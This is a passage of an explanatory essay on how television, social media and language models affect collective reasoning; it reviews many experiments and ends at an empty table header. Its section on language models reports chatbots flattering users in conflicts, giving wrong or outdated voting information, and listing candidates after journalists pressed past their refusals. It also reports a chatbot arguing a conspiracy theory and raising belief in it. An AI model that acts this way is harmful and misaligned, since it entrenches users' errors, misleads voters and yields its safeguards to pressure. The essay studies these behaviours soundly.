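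An extra year of television before school raised average test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. This estimate is too small to distinguish from no effect, but the data rule out harm of more than about 0.03 standard deviations per year. The effects on verbal, reading and general knowledge scores were most positive for children whose families did not mainly speak English at home, whose mothers had not finished high school, or who were not white.

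Gentzkow and Shapiro think this pattern depends on what television replaced. Watching it may hurt a child whose parents would otherwise have read to her, but help a child with little else to learn from. This could also help reconcile the two studies. The American children went from no television to some, whereas Italian families already had RAI's news and educational programs, and Mediaset offered them much more entertainment. The studies also cover different ages and decades. Gentzkow and Shapiro stress that their results apply only to preschool viewing and to 1950s television.

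Both designs compare people who got television early with people who got it late, so they can't detect an effect that reached everyone equally. If television changed how national politicians campaigned, for instance, that change also reached towns without a signal. The studies also tested people individually, and as the jury example shows, a group can become less accurate even when its members do not. The studies offer little support for Bostrom's suggestion that television might have acted on people like a widely used opiate, but they don't settle how it affected collective reasoning.

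### Earlier alarms about new media

Other media caused alarm both before and after television. The psychologist Amy Orben begins *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) with radio. In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Orben compares such worries with recent ones about social media and argues that they follow a cycle.

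When a new technology becomes popular, people fear for the young. Politicians come under pressure to respond and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start again with basic questions, such as whether time spent on the new device is linked to worse health. Before they reach firm conclusions, another technology arrives and public attention shifts to it.

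Scholars have also changed their minds about how powerful media are. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues write that researchers after the First World War thought film, radio and the press strongly influenced opinion. Studies from the 1940s onward found only limited effects, and from about the 1970s other researchers argued that effects depend on the audience and circumstances. Research on false information has gone through the same three positions since 2016.

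This history is a reason to be skeptical when someone says the latest medium is ruining people's minds. It is weaker evidence that the medium is harmless. In Orben's cycle, a worry can fade because people have found a new one, even if nobody has shown it was mistaken. Research with a convincing comparison also tends to come late. When Gentzkow and Shapiro published their results in 2008, most of the children they had studied were in their fifties.

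## Has social media made collective reasoning worse?

Experiments on social media users have mostly found that it has small effects on what people know and how they feel about their political opponents, and some of those effects are good. For example, people who were paid to give up Facebook before the 2020 American election knew less about the news than people who kept using it. But the best-known argument that social media has done serious damage is largely about universities, newspapers and political parties, and researchers can't learn much about these institutions from experiments on individual users.

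### Haidt's argument

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2022), in *Why the Past 10 Years of American Life Have Been Uniquely Stupid*, traced the damage to a few design changes. Before 2009, Facebook showed people their friends' posts with the newest at the top. That year it added the "Like" button, and Twitter added the "Retweet" button, which let users pass a post on to all their followers. Facebook soon copied this with its "Share" button. It also used data on clicks to develop algorithms that showed each user the posts most likely to get a reaction. Haidt cites later research that people are most likely to share posts that provoke emotion, especially anger at groups they don't belong to. Users who wanted an audience therefore had a reason to express anger in public, and those who misjudged a post could face many hateful comments from strangers.

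Haidt compares these tools to dart guns, because a hostile post causes pain without killing anyone. He cites eight studies by the political scientists Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen, who found that being online let a small number of aggressive people attack many more victims, and that others then avoided political discussion. Being online did not make most people more hostile. Haidt also cites a survey of 8,000 Americans by the group More in Common. The groups most likely to have shared political content in the past year were the most left-wing 8% of the population, at 70%, and the most right-wing 6%, at 56%.

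Haidt thinks professors, journalists and leaders became so afraid of public attack that they stopped criticizing ideas they believed were wrong. Bad ideas then became policy in their organizations because nobody challenged them. He calls this "structural stupidity". In his view, Americans have not become less intelligent, but people in these organizations fail to share their views honestly and correct errors.

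His best-known example is David Shor, a policy analyst. During the protests after the killing of George Floyd in 2020, Shor tweeted a link to a study which found that violent protests in the 1960s had reduced the Democratic vote in nearby counties. People on Twitter accused him of "anti-Blackness", and his employer soon dismissed him, though it has denied that the tweet was the reason. Even if it was, one dismissal can't show how common such fear is or whether it has grown. Haidt supports this step mostly with cases of this kind, although it is the step that most needs measurement.

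Haidt accepts that the parties in Congress began moving apart in the 1970s and 1980s, long before social media, and that the platforms have given some people a voice they lacked. After Meta, which owns Facebook, responded to his essay, he replied in July 2022 with an article called "Yes, Social Media Really Is Undermining Democracy".

### What users know

Paying some users to leave a platform is the most direct way to find out what it does to them. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, did this with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had been spending more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. The rest got $25 to stay off for one week, so the experiment measures the effect of five more weeks away.

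People who left Facebook became worse at telling recent news events from made-up ones, by about 0.10 standard deviations. They were less likely to know, for instance, that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. They did about 0.04 standard deviations better on a second test, which mixed true statements with false claims circulating at the time. That gain fell short of the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance, but people who left were less likely to believe that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. Both effects are small compared with the gap between college graduates and everyone else, which was more than half a standard deviation on each test.

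Facebook users seem to have picked up more real news, and perhaps more false stories too. A false story can do more harm than missing a piece of news, such as the name of a new judge, which is easy to look up. Someone who believes in millions of fake ballots may refuse to accept an election result. Yet leaving Facebook had no significant effect on whether people thought American elections were free of fraud, or on a broader measure of how legitimate they considered those elections.

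In an experiment with 2,897 participants before the 2018 midterms, people who left Facebook for a month also knew less about the news. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a similar result from the 2022 French presidential election. It also combines several experiments and estimates that leaving Facebook makes people slightly happier, by about 0.05 standard deviations.

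*The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026) followed two groups of Americans, one during the 2020 election campaign and one during the COVID-19 pandemic, without paying anyone to quit social media. Tracking software recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram. Before each survey, the researchers looked for news stories that had recently spread widely online, then asked participants whether the main claims were true. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, participants averaged about 0.75, and the tracking data showed no link between that score and time spent on any of the four platforms.

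Li and colleagues questioned each person several times, so they could compare people with themselves over time. This controls for lasting differences in education or intelligence. But they measured how long people spent on a platform, not what they saw there, so an hour of cooking videos counted the same as an hour of vaccine rumors.

This matters because a small number of people consume a disproportionate share of false content, according to earlier work cited by Li and colleagues. That is a good objection to the idea that most people see a lot of it, but it also means that averages can hide serious harm. Suppose false stories shift the beliefs of 2% of users by a full standard deviation and have no effect on anyone else. The average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations, which most experiments would miss. Whether such a small group matters to a society depends on what its members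 do, but they might be enough to start a riot or decide a party primary.

### Hostility between parties

Researchers often study affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own political side than about the other. Allcott and colleagues measured it among people who had left Facebook or Instagram. Three other teams kept people on a platform and changed what they saw:

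- Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups further down people's feeds.
- Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid people to use either the feed that X's algorithm chooses or a chronological one with posts only from accounts they follow.
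- Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to show people fewer or more hostile political posts on X.

| Experiment | Participants | Change | Duration | Effect on feelings about the other side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allcott and colleagues | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | Some left the platform | 5 weeks longer than the rest | Polarization about 0.03 standard deviations lower, not significant |
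| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded sources cut from 54% to 36% of the feed | 3 months | None detected; an effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more is ruled out |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X | Algorithm switched on or off | About 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 727 on X | 91% less exposure to hostile posts | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale |
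| Piccardi and colleagues | 529 on X | 23% more exposure to hostile posts | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder |

These effects are close to zero in standard deviations, but they could still be large compared with how fast polarization has grown. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. Five weeks without Facebook may have undone about a year and a half of that growth, though the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to three years' worth. The largest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out equals almost six years of growth.

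The same figures also suggest that Facebook didn't cause most of the increase. At 0.021 standard deviations a year, polarization would have risen by almost 0.9 between 1978 and 2020, and leaving Facebook for five weeks reduced polarization by at most about 7% of that amount. The rise also began some 25 years before the first big platforms appeared. But Haidt's argument requires the rise to have sped up after 2009, and an average over four decades doesn't show whether it did.

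Fast resharing and algorithms that reward reactions play a large role in his argument. Academics working with Meta tested both during the 2020 election. In one experiment, they replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. Gauthier and colleagues report that people then saw quite different political content and used the platforms less, but that the change had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. Another study, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, found that reshares spread political news further but did not detectably affect beliefs or opinions.

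Nyhan and colleagues come close to testing another of his points, that people think better when they meet those who disagree with them. In 2020 the median American user got about half of their Facebook content from politically like-minded sources and 15% from the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters from their own side, so extreme echo chambers were not the norm. When the researchers reduced the like-minded posts, most of the replacements came from sources that leaned neither way, so the experiment is weaker evidence about hearing more from the other side than about hearing less from one's own.

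Piccardi and colleagues' result is the exception, perhaps because they targeted only the kind of post that seemed most likely to do harm. They used a language model to check each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and a biased view of the facts, and classified a post as hostile if it contained at least four. Before the changes began, such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw.

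The researchers estimate that the changes in warmth after one week were equal to three or more years of the national trend. These estimates are rough, and the true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large. The effects also can't keep adding up at the same rate. If every week with more hostile posts cooled people by another 2.5 degrees, they would cool by 130 degrees in a year, on a 100-degree scale. The effect must level off or fade, and the final survey came only a day after the experiment ended. Participants reported more anger and sadness while reading hostile posts, but not in that final survey.

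One of their findings complicates Haidt's account of why anger spreads. Political posts got more likes and reposts than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate political ones. An algorithm that favors posts people react to would then promote hostile political posts because they are political, and no more than it promotes moderate ones.

X feeds also contain much more politics than Facebook feeds. About 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020 was political, compared with about half of the posts in the X feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected. This difference could explain why changes on Facebook had so little effect on political feelings, but not why turning on X's algorithm left hostility between the parties unchanged. That experiment changed the whole mix of posts, so any extra hostile posts came with more entertainment.

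### When the alternative is worse

Experiments on leaving a platform compare using it with whatever people do instead. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left Facebook for a week around the commemoration of genocide came to think less well of other ethnic groups. *How Do Social Media Influence Ethnic Polarization*, from CSMaP, the New York University center that ran the study, reports that the effect was stronger among people living in ethnically uniform areas. If all of someone's neighbors belong to the same group, Facebook may be one of the few places where they come across people from other groups.

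In *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023) repeated the experiment in Cyprus and found no overall effect, so the Bosnian finding is not a reason to expect Facebook to improve ethnic relations elsewhere. In one part of the Cyprus sample, though, the result again depended on how ethnically mixed people's offline contacts were. The Bosnian finding does suggest that the same platform could increase hostility in one place and reduce it in another, much as early television may have helped or hurt children depending on what it replaced.

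### A feed that leans one way

In an experiment in the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm affected opinions on particular issues. About a quarter of their participants were already using the chronological feed. When the researchers switched some of them to the algorithmic feed, their views shifted toward conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. These participants were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, positively.

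Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no such effect. The researchers think this is because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Among participants who had shared their account details, 11.7% of those who spent seven weeks with the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People keep following such accounts after they switch the algorithm off, so they keep seeing many of the same posts. This could also explain why the experiment with chronological feeds on Meta's platforms found no effect, since its participants had already used the algorithm for years.

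Another explanation is that the two groups were different kinds of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to have been to college. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they could not adjust for personality.

The change in sources is more relevant than the move to the right, which is no more a sign of bad reasoning than a vote for Berlusconi was. Posts from news organizations made up 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the algorithmic one, while posts from political activists made up 22% and 27%. People who rely on activists probably get less original reporting, although activists can be right when newspapers are wrong.

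The algorithm also raised the share of political posts that were conservative, both for Democrats and for other users. A feed that pushes everybody the same way acts like the adviser shared by 101 voters. If the whole public moved by 0.12 standard deviations on an evenly divided question, the split would become about 55 to 45, though nobody would notice much change in themselves. The experiment doesn't show that this has happened, and the effect seems to have been confined to Republicans and independents. A different owner could also choose a different algorithm.

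In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, says that the effects are small by the usual conventions but appeared after just seven weeks, while people have used such feeds for years. The accounts people keep following are a reason to think the effect lasts, but it is less clear that it keeps growing.

### Whether lost trust is a harm

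Haidt also argues that social media erodes trust in governments, news media and other institutions. He relies on a research review, then a working paper, led by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and Lisa Oswald, which concluded that most of the reported links between digital media use and trust appeared harmful to democracy. The review also linked social media to polarization, populism and misinformation. Some of the studies it covered found benefits, especially in less developed democracies.

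An association between social media use and distrust of the government can run in either direction, since people who already distrust the government may go online to find others who agree with them. Experiments give less cause for concern. People who left Facebook during the 2020 election came to trust political information there slightly less, and their trust in other news sources did not change.

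Trust can also fall for good reasons, such as an accurate report on bribery. Haidt mentions an international survey in which China and the United Arab Emirates had some of the highest levels of trust in institutions, while the United States, Britain, Spain and South Korea came near the bottom. He takes this as a warning about democracies. But high reported trust isn't necessarily a sign of good collective reasoning, because people will also report it if they never hear criticism of their government or are afraid to repeat that criticism to a pollster.

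Haidt himself doubts that the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment would have been nearly as successful without the platforms. Companies that lost trust because the movement exposed them for protecting harassers hadn't deserved that trust. Lost trust counts as damage only if it went further than the misconduct justified or spread to institutions that had done nothing wrong. A good test would be whether trust falls mainly where officials really are corrupt, which national survey averages can't show.

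### What experiments on individuals leave out

Haidt could be right about institutions even if every one of these experiments is accurate. Suppose a person's hostility to the other party depends partly on whether they use a platform themselves and partly on how many others use it:

hostility = a × own use + b × share of the public using it

Own use is 1 for a user and 0 for someone who has left. The first term covers what people see in their own feeds. The second covers everything that reaches them whether or not they use social media, including what their friends repeat in conversation, which stories newspapers choose and how politicians campaign.

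An experiment on individuals measures a but not b, because the people who leave and the people who stay live in the same society. Allcott and colleagues paid about 5,400 people to leave Facebook for six weeks, while 231 million people in the United States used it every month. If a is 0.03, such an experiment will find 0.03 whether b is 0.30, which makes the platform's full effect 0.33, or −0.10, which makes it −0.07, an overall reduction in hostility. Allcott and colleagues also warn that closing Facebook altogether could change how people get information and what the media cover.

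Indirect effects can be larger than direct ones. In 2010 researchers sent messages encouraging people to vote to 61 million Facebook users. According to *Social influence and political mobilization*, the messages directly led about 60,000 more people to vote and indirectly led another 280,000 to do so, through their friends. More than four fifths of the effect was therefore indirect. These results don't show how large the indirect effect is for hostility toward the other party, which may spread between friends less easily than voting does.

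Leaving social media might do almost nothing to protect a person from the kind of harm that worries Haidt most. A professor who deletes her account can still be attacked on X, so she has as much reason to keep quiet as before. If she does, her students and readers lose her criticism whether or not they use the platform. An experiment on leaving would find no effect whether this harm was severe or nonexistent, so people who accept Haidt's account can't treat these results as support for it.

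The experiments are also too short to capture changes that might take years, such as in how a newspaper picks stories or what kind of candidate a party chooses. Their results also depend on who takes part. The study by Allcott and colleagues did not include Facebook users who would not give up their accounts for $150, and Facebook may affect those people most.

The platform may also have been unusual during the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues warn that companies can change their algorithms at any time without telling researchers. If a company made its feeds calmer for everyone before an election, an experiment during the campaign would measure the effect of the calmer version and could make the ordinary one look harmless. The 2018 experiment reduced polarization on political issues by 0.10 standard deviations, but Allcott and colleagues found no effect in theirs. They suggest this may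 be because people hear about politics everywhere during a presidential election.

### How to look for slower changes

Researchers need to compare whole communities to measure effects that spread from person to person. They could pay most of the students at some colleges to leave a platform for a year, and compare those colleges with others. This would capture how students affect each other. But it would be very expensive, because a hundred students at one college provide much less evidence than a hundred students spread across a hundred colleges. It would still miss changes in national politics, which affect every college.

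A cheaper approach is to use differences that already exist, as economists did with the spread of television. *When Facebook Is the Internet* compares parts of Myanmar with and without mobile phone coverage, since most people there went online through the Facebook app. It finds no general link between access and ethnic conflict, despite evidence of a hate campaign on Facebook. The one possible exception was the crisis over the Rohingya, a persecuted minority, where the evidence was only suggestive. *Social Media Alone Isn't Making Us More Intolerant* (Samet, Arriola and Matanock, 2025) also draws on evidence from Myanmar. Comparing places in this way can pick up effects on people who never open the app, but violence is a very crude measure of how well a society reasons.

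Researchers could test Haidt's claim about fear by asking the staff of many universities or newsrooms what they think of a policy, first anonymously and then under their own names. If he is right, the gap between the two sets of answers should widen after a colleague is attacked online, and more so where staff are more exposed to such attacks. The organizations with the widest gaps should also take longer to drop policies that fail. The study would have to run for several years and would ideally start before a new platform or feature arrived, since nobody can now measure how freely people spoke in 2008.

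## Do language models make collective reasoning worse or better?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seem to help their users in some ways and harm them in others. In experiments, high-school students who practiced mathematics with ChatGPT did worse on a later test, and people who discussed a quarrel with a flattering chatbot were more certain they were right than people who talked to a more candid one. But people who ask chatbots about politics tend to end up better informed. Almost all the experimental evidence is about individuals. For groups, researchers have some data from science and programming and a few mathematical models.

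This section is about ordinary use of language models, where nobody is trying to mislead anyone. Such use might make people's ideas more alike, make them overconfident through flattery, give them less practice in thinking, or make their beliefs more or less accurate.

### Sameness

When millions of people put similar questions to a few chatbots, they may get much the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for this in answers to requests with no single right answer, such as writing a slogan. They picked 100 requests from real conversations and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They compared the answers using software that turns a text's meaning into a list of numbers and gives any two texts a similarity score, which is 1 for identical texts.

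When a model answered the same request more than once, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the words "sleek, without compromising". Someone who consults several chatbots may therefore get less variety than they expect.

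Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think these scores exaggerate the problem. Two descriptions of iPhone cases, however original, will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. The researchers therefore examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness remains after this correction. Changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, which suggests users could get more variety by asking for it.

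In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time, and most compared it to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this with 15 newer models, and a river appeared in about 80% of the answers. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried. Neither team collected answers from people, many of whom would probably also mention a river, so we don't know whether chatbots' writing is less varied than the human writing it might replace.

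Shared metaphors also matter less to collective reasoning than shared errors do, and neither team measured errors. If a popular chatbot gets a question wrong, its users make the same mistake, like the 101 voters who followed one adviser.

Scientists' use of AI provides some evidence of how it affects groups. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, later accepted by *Nature*) analyzed 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations, and began leading projects 1.37 years earlier. But their work as a whole covered a narrower range of topics and moved toward the areas with the most data.

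If AI caused both effects, each scientist has a good reason to use it even though science as a whole explores less. But scientists who adopt AI may already have been more productive or worked in fields with a lot of data. The papers also span several eras of AI, and many involved tools quite unlike a chatbot.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result, that research using AI tends to be more novel by measures such as whether it combines existing ideas in unusual ways. Both findings could be true. A hundred papers on protein structure might each combine ideas in an unusual way and still leave other parts of biology neglected. We can't tell from either study whether that is a loss, because it depends on what scientists would have found in the neglected areas.

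### Flattery

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) measured how often chatbots take the user's side. Across 11 models, chatbots endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where readers had blamed the writer, and the models found the writer not at fault in 51% of them.

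The comparison depends on which people the models are measured against. Cheng and colleagues took their human answers from professional advice columnists and popular Reddit replies, which they note probably reflect American norms. Strangers who judge quarrels for fun may also be harsher than the friends someone would otherwise ask.

Their experiments are better evidence of harm. In one, 804 people read about a conflict, imagined that they were the person at fault, and saw a chatbot's reply. On a seven-point scale, those who got a flattering reply rated themselves about 2 points more in the right than those who got a frank one. They were also about 1.5 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

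In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The flattering version left people about 1 point more certain they were right than the frank version did, and half a point less willing to make amends. These effects are smaller, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about their own quarrels. They are also more realistic, because the researchers set the chatbot to flatter about as much as commercial chatbots did.

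Everyone in these experiments got a reply from one version or the other, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery making people more certain and how much from frankness making them less certain. The experiments also measured people's stated intentions soon after the conversation. And in a real conflict, some of the participants may have been right.

Participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. This could make the problem hard to fix, because a company that trains its models on users' ratings will tend to make them more flattering, and one that doesn't may lose customers to a competitor.

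Suppose two flatmates quarrel over the cleaning and each asks a chatbot for advice. If both become a point more certain of being right, they will find it harder to settle the matter. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering version of the chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the added certainty. Nobody in the study had an opponent who was also using a chatbot, so applying the findings to the flatmates is an extrapolation.

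Flattery could damage collective reasoning in almost the opposite way from sameness. A chatbot that agrees with everyone leaves each person with their existing errors, which may still cancel out in a vote. But agreement can also make people surer of themselves, which gives them less reason to listen to anyone who could correct them.

### Less practice in thinking

People who let a chatbot do their thinking may get worse at doing it themselves. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this in mathematics classes at a large Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms took part, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Over four 90-minute sessions, some practiced with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer,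 and some without AI. They then took a test on the same topics without any help. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results:

| Practiced with | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Test score, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Version that gave hints | 127% more | No difference |

The students with ordinary ChatGPT seem to have used it to get answers and learned less as a result. Students whose chatbot gave hints avoided this harm. They solved more than twice as many practice problems as students who worked alone but knew no more afterward, so success with a chatbot's help is a poor guide to what someone has learned. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, so they might not notice that they needed more practice.

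The experiment was short and used an early chatbot. *PAUSE* (2026) summarizes a longer-term analysis of 3.2 million exercises on a tutoring program. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could solve, and later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they remembered.

A small study from the MIT Media Lab got far more attention. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write essays while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. Those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays, and often couldn't quote from what they had just written. In a final session, people who had previously used ChatGPT wrote without it and did worse than those who had never used it, an effect the researchers called "cognitive debt".

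*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people took part in that last session. Not all of them were giving up ChatGPT, and those who had worked unaided from the start had more practice at the task. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in a published comment on the study for a more conservative reading of its results. Neuroscientists disagree about whether weaker connectivity indicates any impairment. Someone using a calculator will probably show less brain activity than someone doing long division, but this difference alone doesn't establish whether the calculator user can still divide.

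The school experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that chatbots can reduce learning, but it measured students one at a time. A group can have a related problem when several people need to understand the same thing to do a task. For example, the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls a team's loss of shared understanding of a program "cognitive debt". If AI wrote most of the code and nobody studied it, the team may not know how to fix the program when it fails, even if each member is still a good programmer.

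### Models of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines what would happen if everyone put in less effort at once. It assumes that a good decision requires both general and specific knowledge. To treat a patient, for example, a doctor has to know how the disease works and what is unusual about this person. When she studies a difficult case, she learns about her patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge. Other doctors get most of the benefit of that addition, so she doesn't consider it when deciding how hard to work.

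Now suppose an AI system gives the doctor the information she needs about her patient. Her decisions improve, but she has less reason to study the case. If every doctor studies less, medical knowledge grows more slowly. Eventually the AI's advice becomes less useful too, because doctors don't have enough general knowledge to use it.

In the model, general knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. Its stock, measured by how precisely people know the facts they all need, follows this rule:

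1 / next stock = 1 / (current stock + new learning) + drift

Drift is how fast the world changes. If drift is 0.5 and people add 1 unit of learning in each period, a stock of knowledge of 1 stays at 1. If AI permanently halves the learning to 0.5, the stock falls to about 0.78 and stays there rather than falling to zero.

Knowledge vanishes only if people keep learning less as the stock of knowledge shrinks. This can happen in the model because studying a case is less rewarding for a doctor who knows little medicine. But Acemoglu and colleagues' condition for knowledge to vanish implies that, when people are making little effort, a 10% fall in the reward for effort must reduce effort by more than about a third. If people respond less strongly than this, AI can reduce the stock of knowledge but can't destroy it. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*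 that nobody has measured how strongly people respond.

The result also depends on the assumptions that specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge and that AI supplies only specific knowledge. The second assumption is doubtful, since AI has already helped scientists design new proteins, as Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention. In an extension of the model where AI also generates general knowledge, but not well enough to replace people, the stock of general knowledge never falls to zero. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, which leaves out older people who pass on what they know.

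Kallel and El Louadi add that people might put the effort they save into something else. A doctor who spends less time on routine diagnoses could do research, and medical knowledge might then grow more than before. They think firm evidence of this happening on a large scale would refute the model's central mechanism.

The best evidence for the model comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly ask and answer questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Programmers who ask a chatbot instead may get good help, but the next person with the same problem won't find the answer online. We can't tell from these figures whether programmers are learning less or have only moved their discussions to private places, but either way less of what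 they learn is public.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, suggests that the design of AI systems also matters. Its model, like the collapse model, describes an imaginary society, in which an AI system learns from what people believe and people then learn from the system. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves people's beliefs across a wide range of conditions. Systems that each learn from one community or topic do reliably improve them, and replacing those systems with a single global one makes people learn worse about at least one topic.

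### Accuracy

Chatbots can also affect collective reasoning by giving right or wrong answers. Just before the American midterm elections in November 2026, McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, on a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date. According to Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

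On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. With error rates this different, the chatbots can't all have made the same mistakes, so a voter who compared their answers would have caught some of them. In Spanish, 32% of answers to voting questions were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

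Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the companies' replies to NPR. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said the researchers had done part of the test through its interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared both ways of accessing the chatbot and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

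OpenAI's reply seems to concern a separate test in which NPR's journalists pressed five chatbots to say whom to vote for. All five refused at first, but four eventually listed candidates, often after the journalists said they were in a hurry. OpenAI said an experiment designed to produce a particular response didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

Data from Anthropic support OpenAI's point about typical use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in one week in September, about one in 10,000 American conversations with Claude included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often asked for information, such as where candidates stood on an issue. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to want help deciding in obscure contests, such as elections for judges. Voters in these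 contests have few other sources, so an error in a chatbot's answer could have more influence there than in a race for governor.

To know whether chatbots leave people worse informed, we need to compare them with other ways of finding out. People who don't ask a chatbot will ask someone else or guess, so a chatbot's error rate isn't enough to answer the question. In trials in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had some people ask chatbots about political issues and others search the web. Both groups became better informed, by about the same amount.

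Other results are also encouraging. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which Semra Sevi of the University of Toronto and colleagues let nearly 2,900 voters under 35 with no party allegiance discuss the parties' policies with a chatbot. The researchers found large gains in knowledge. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. Caulfield, an expert NPR interviewed, said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if that many students did as well with an ordinary search engine.

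Chatbots can sometimes change even firmly held false beliefs. In 2024 the psychologist Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that, among people who accepted a conspiracy theory, a short conversation with a chatbot reduced belief in it by about a fifth, and the effect was still there two months later. A 2026 follow-up found that a chatbot instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory could increase belief about as much as one arguing against it could reduce it. The 2024 result therefore depended on the researchers' instructions to the chatbot. In ordinary use, the effect will depend on the chatbot's default behavior and on how the user phrases the question.

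### From one user to a whole society

Chatbots can affect people who never use them. A programmer who avoids them still finds fewer new answers on Stack Overflow because others have stopped posting there. As with social media, experiments on individual users would not detect this loss.

| Mechanism | Shown for individuals | Shown for groups | Only modeled or supposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
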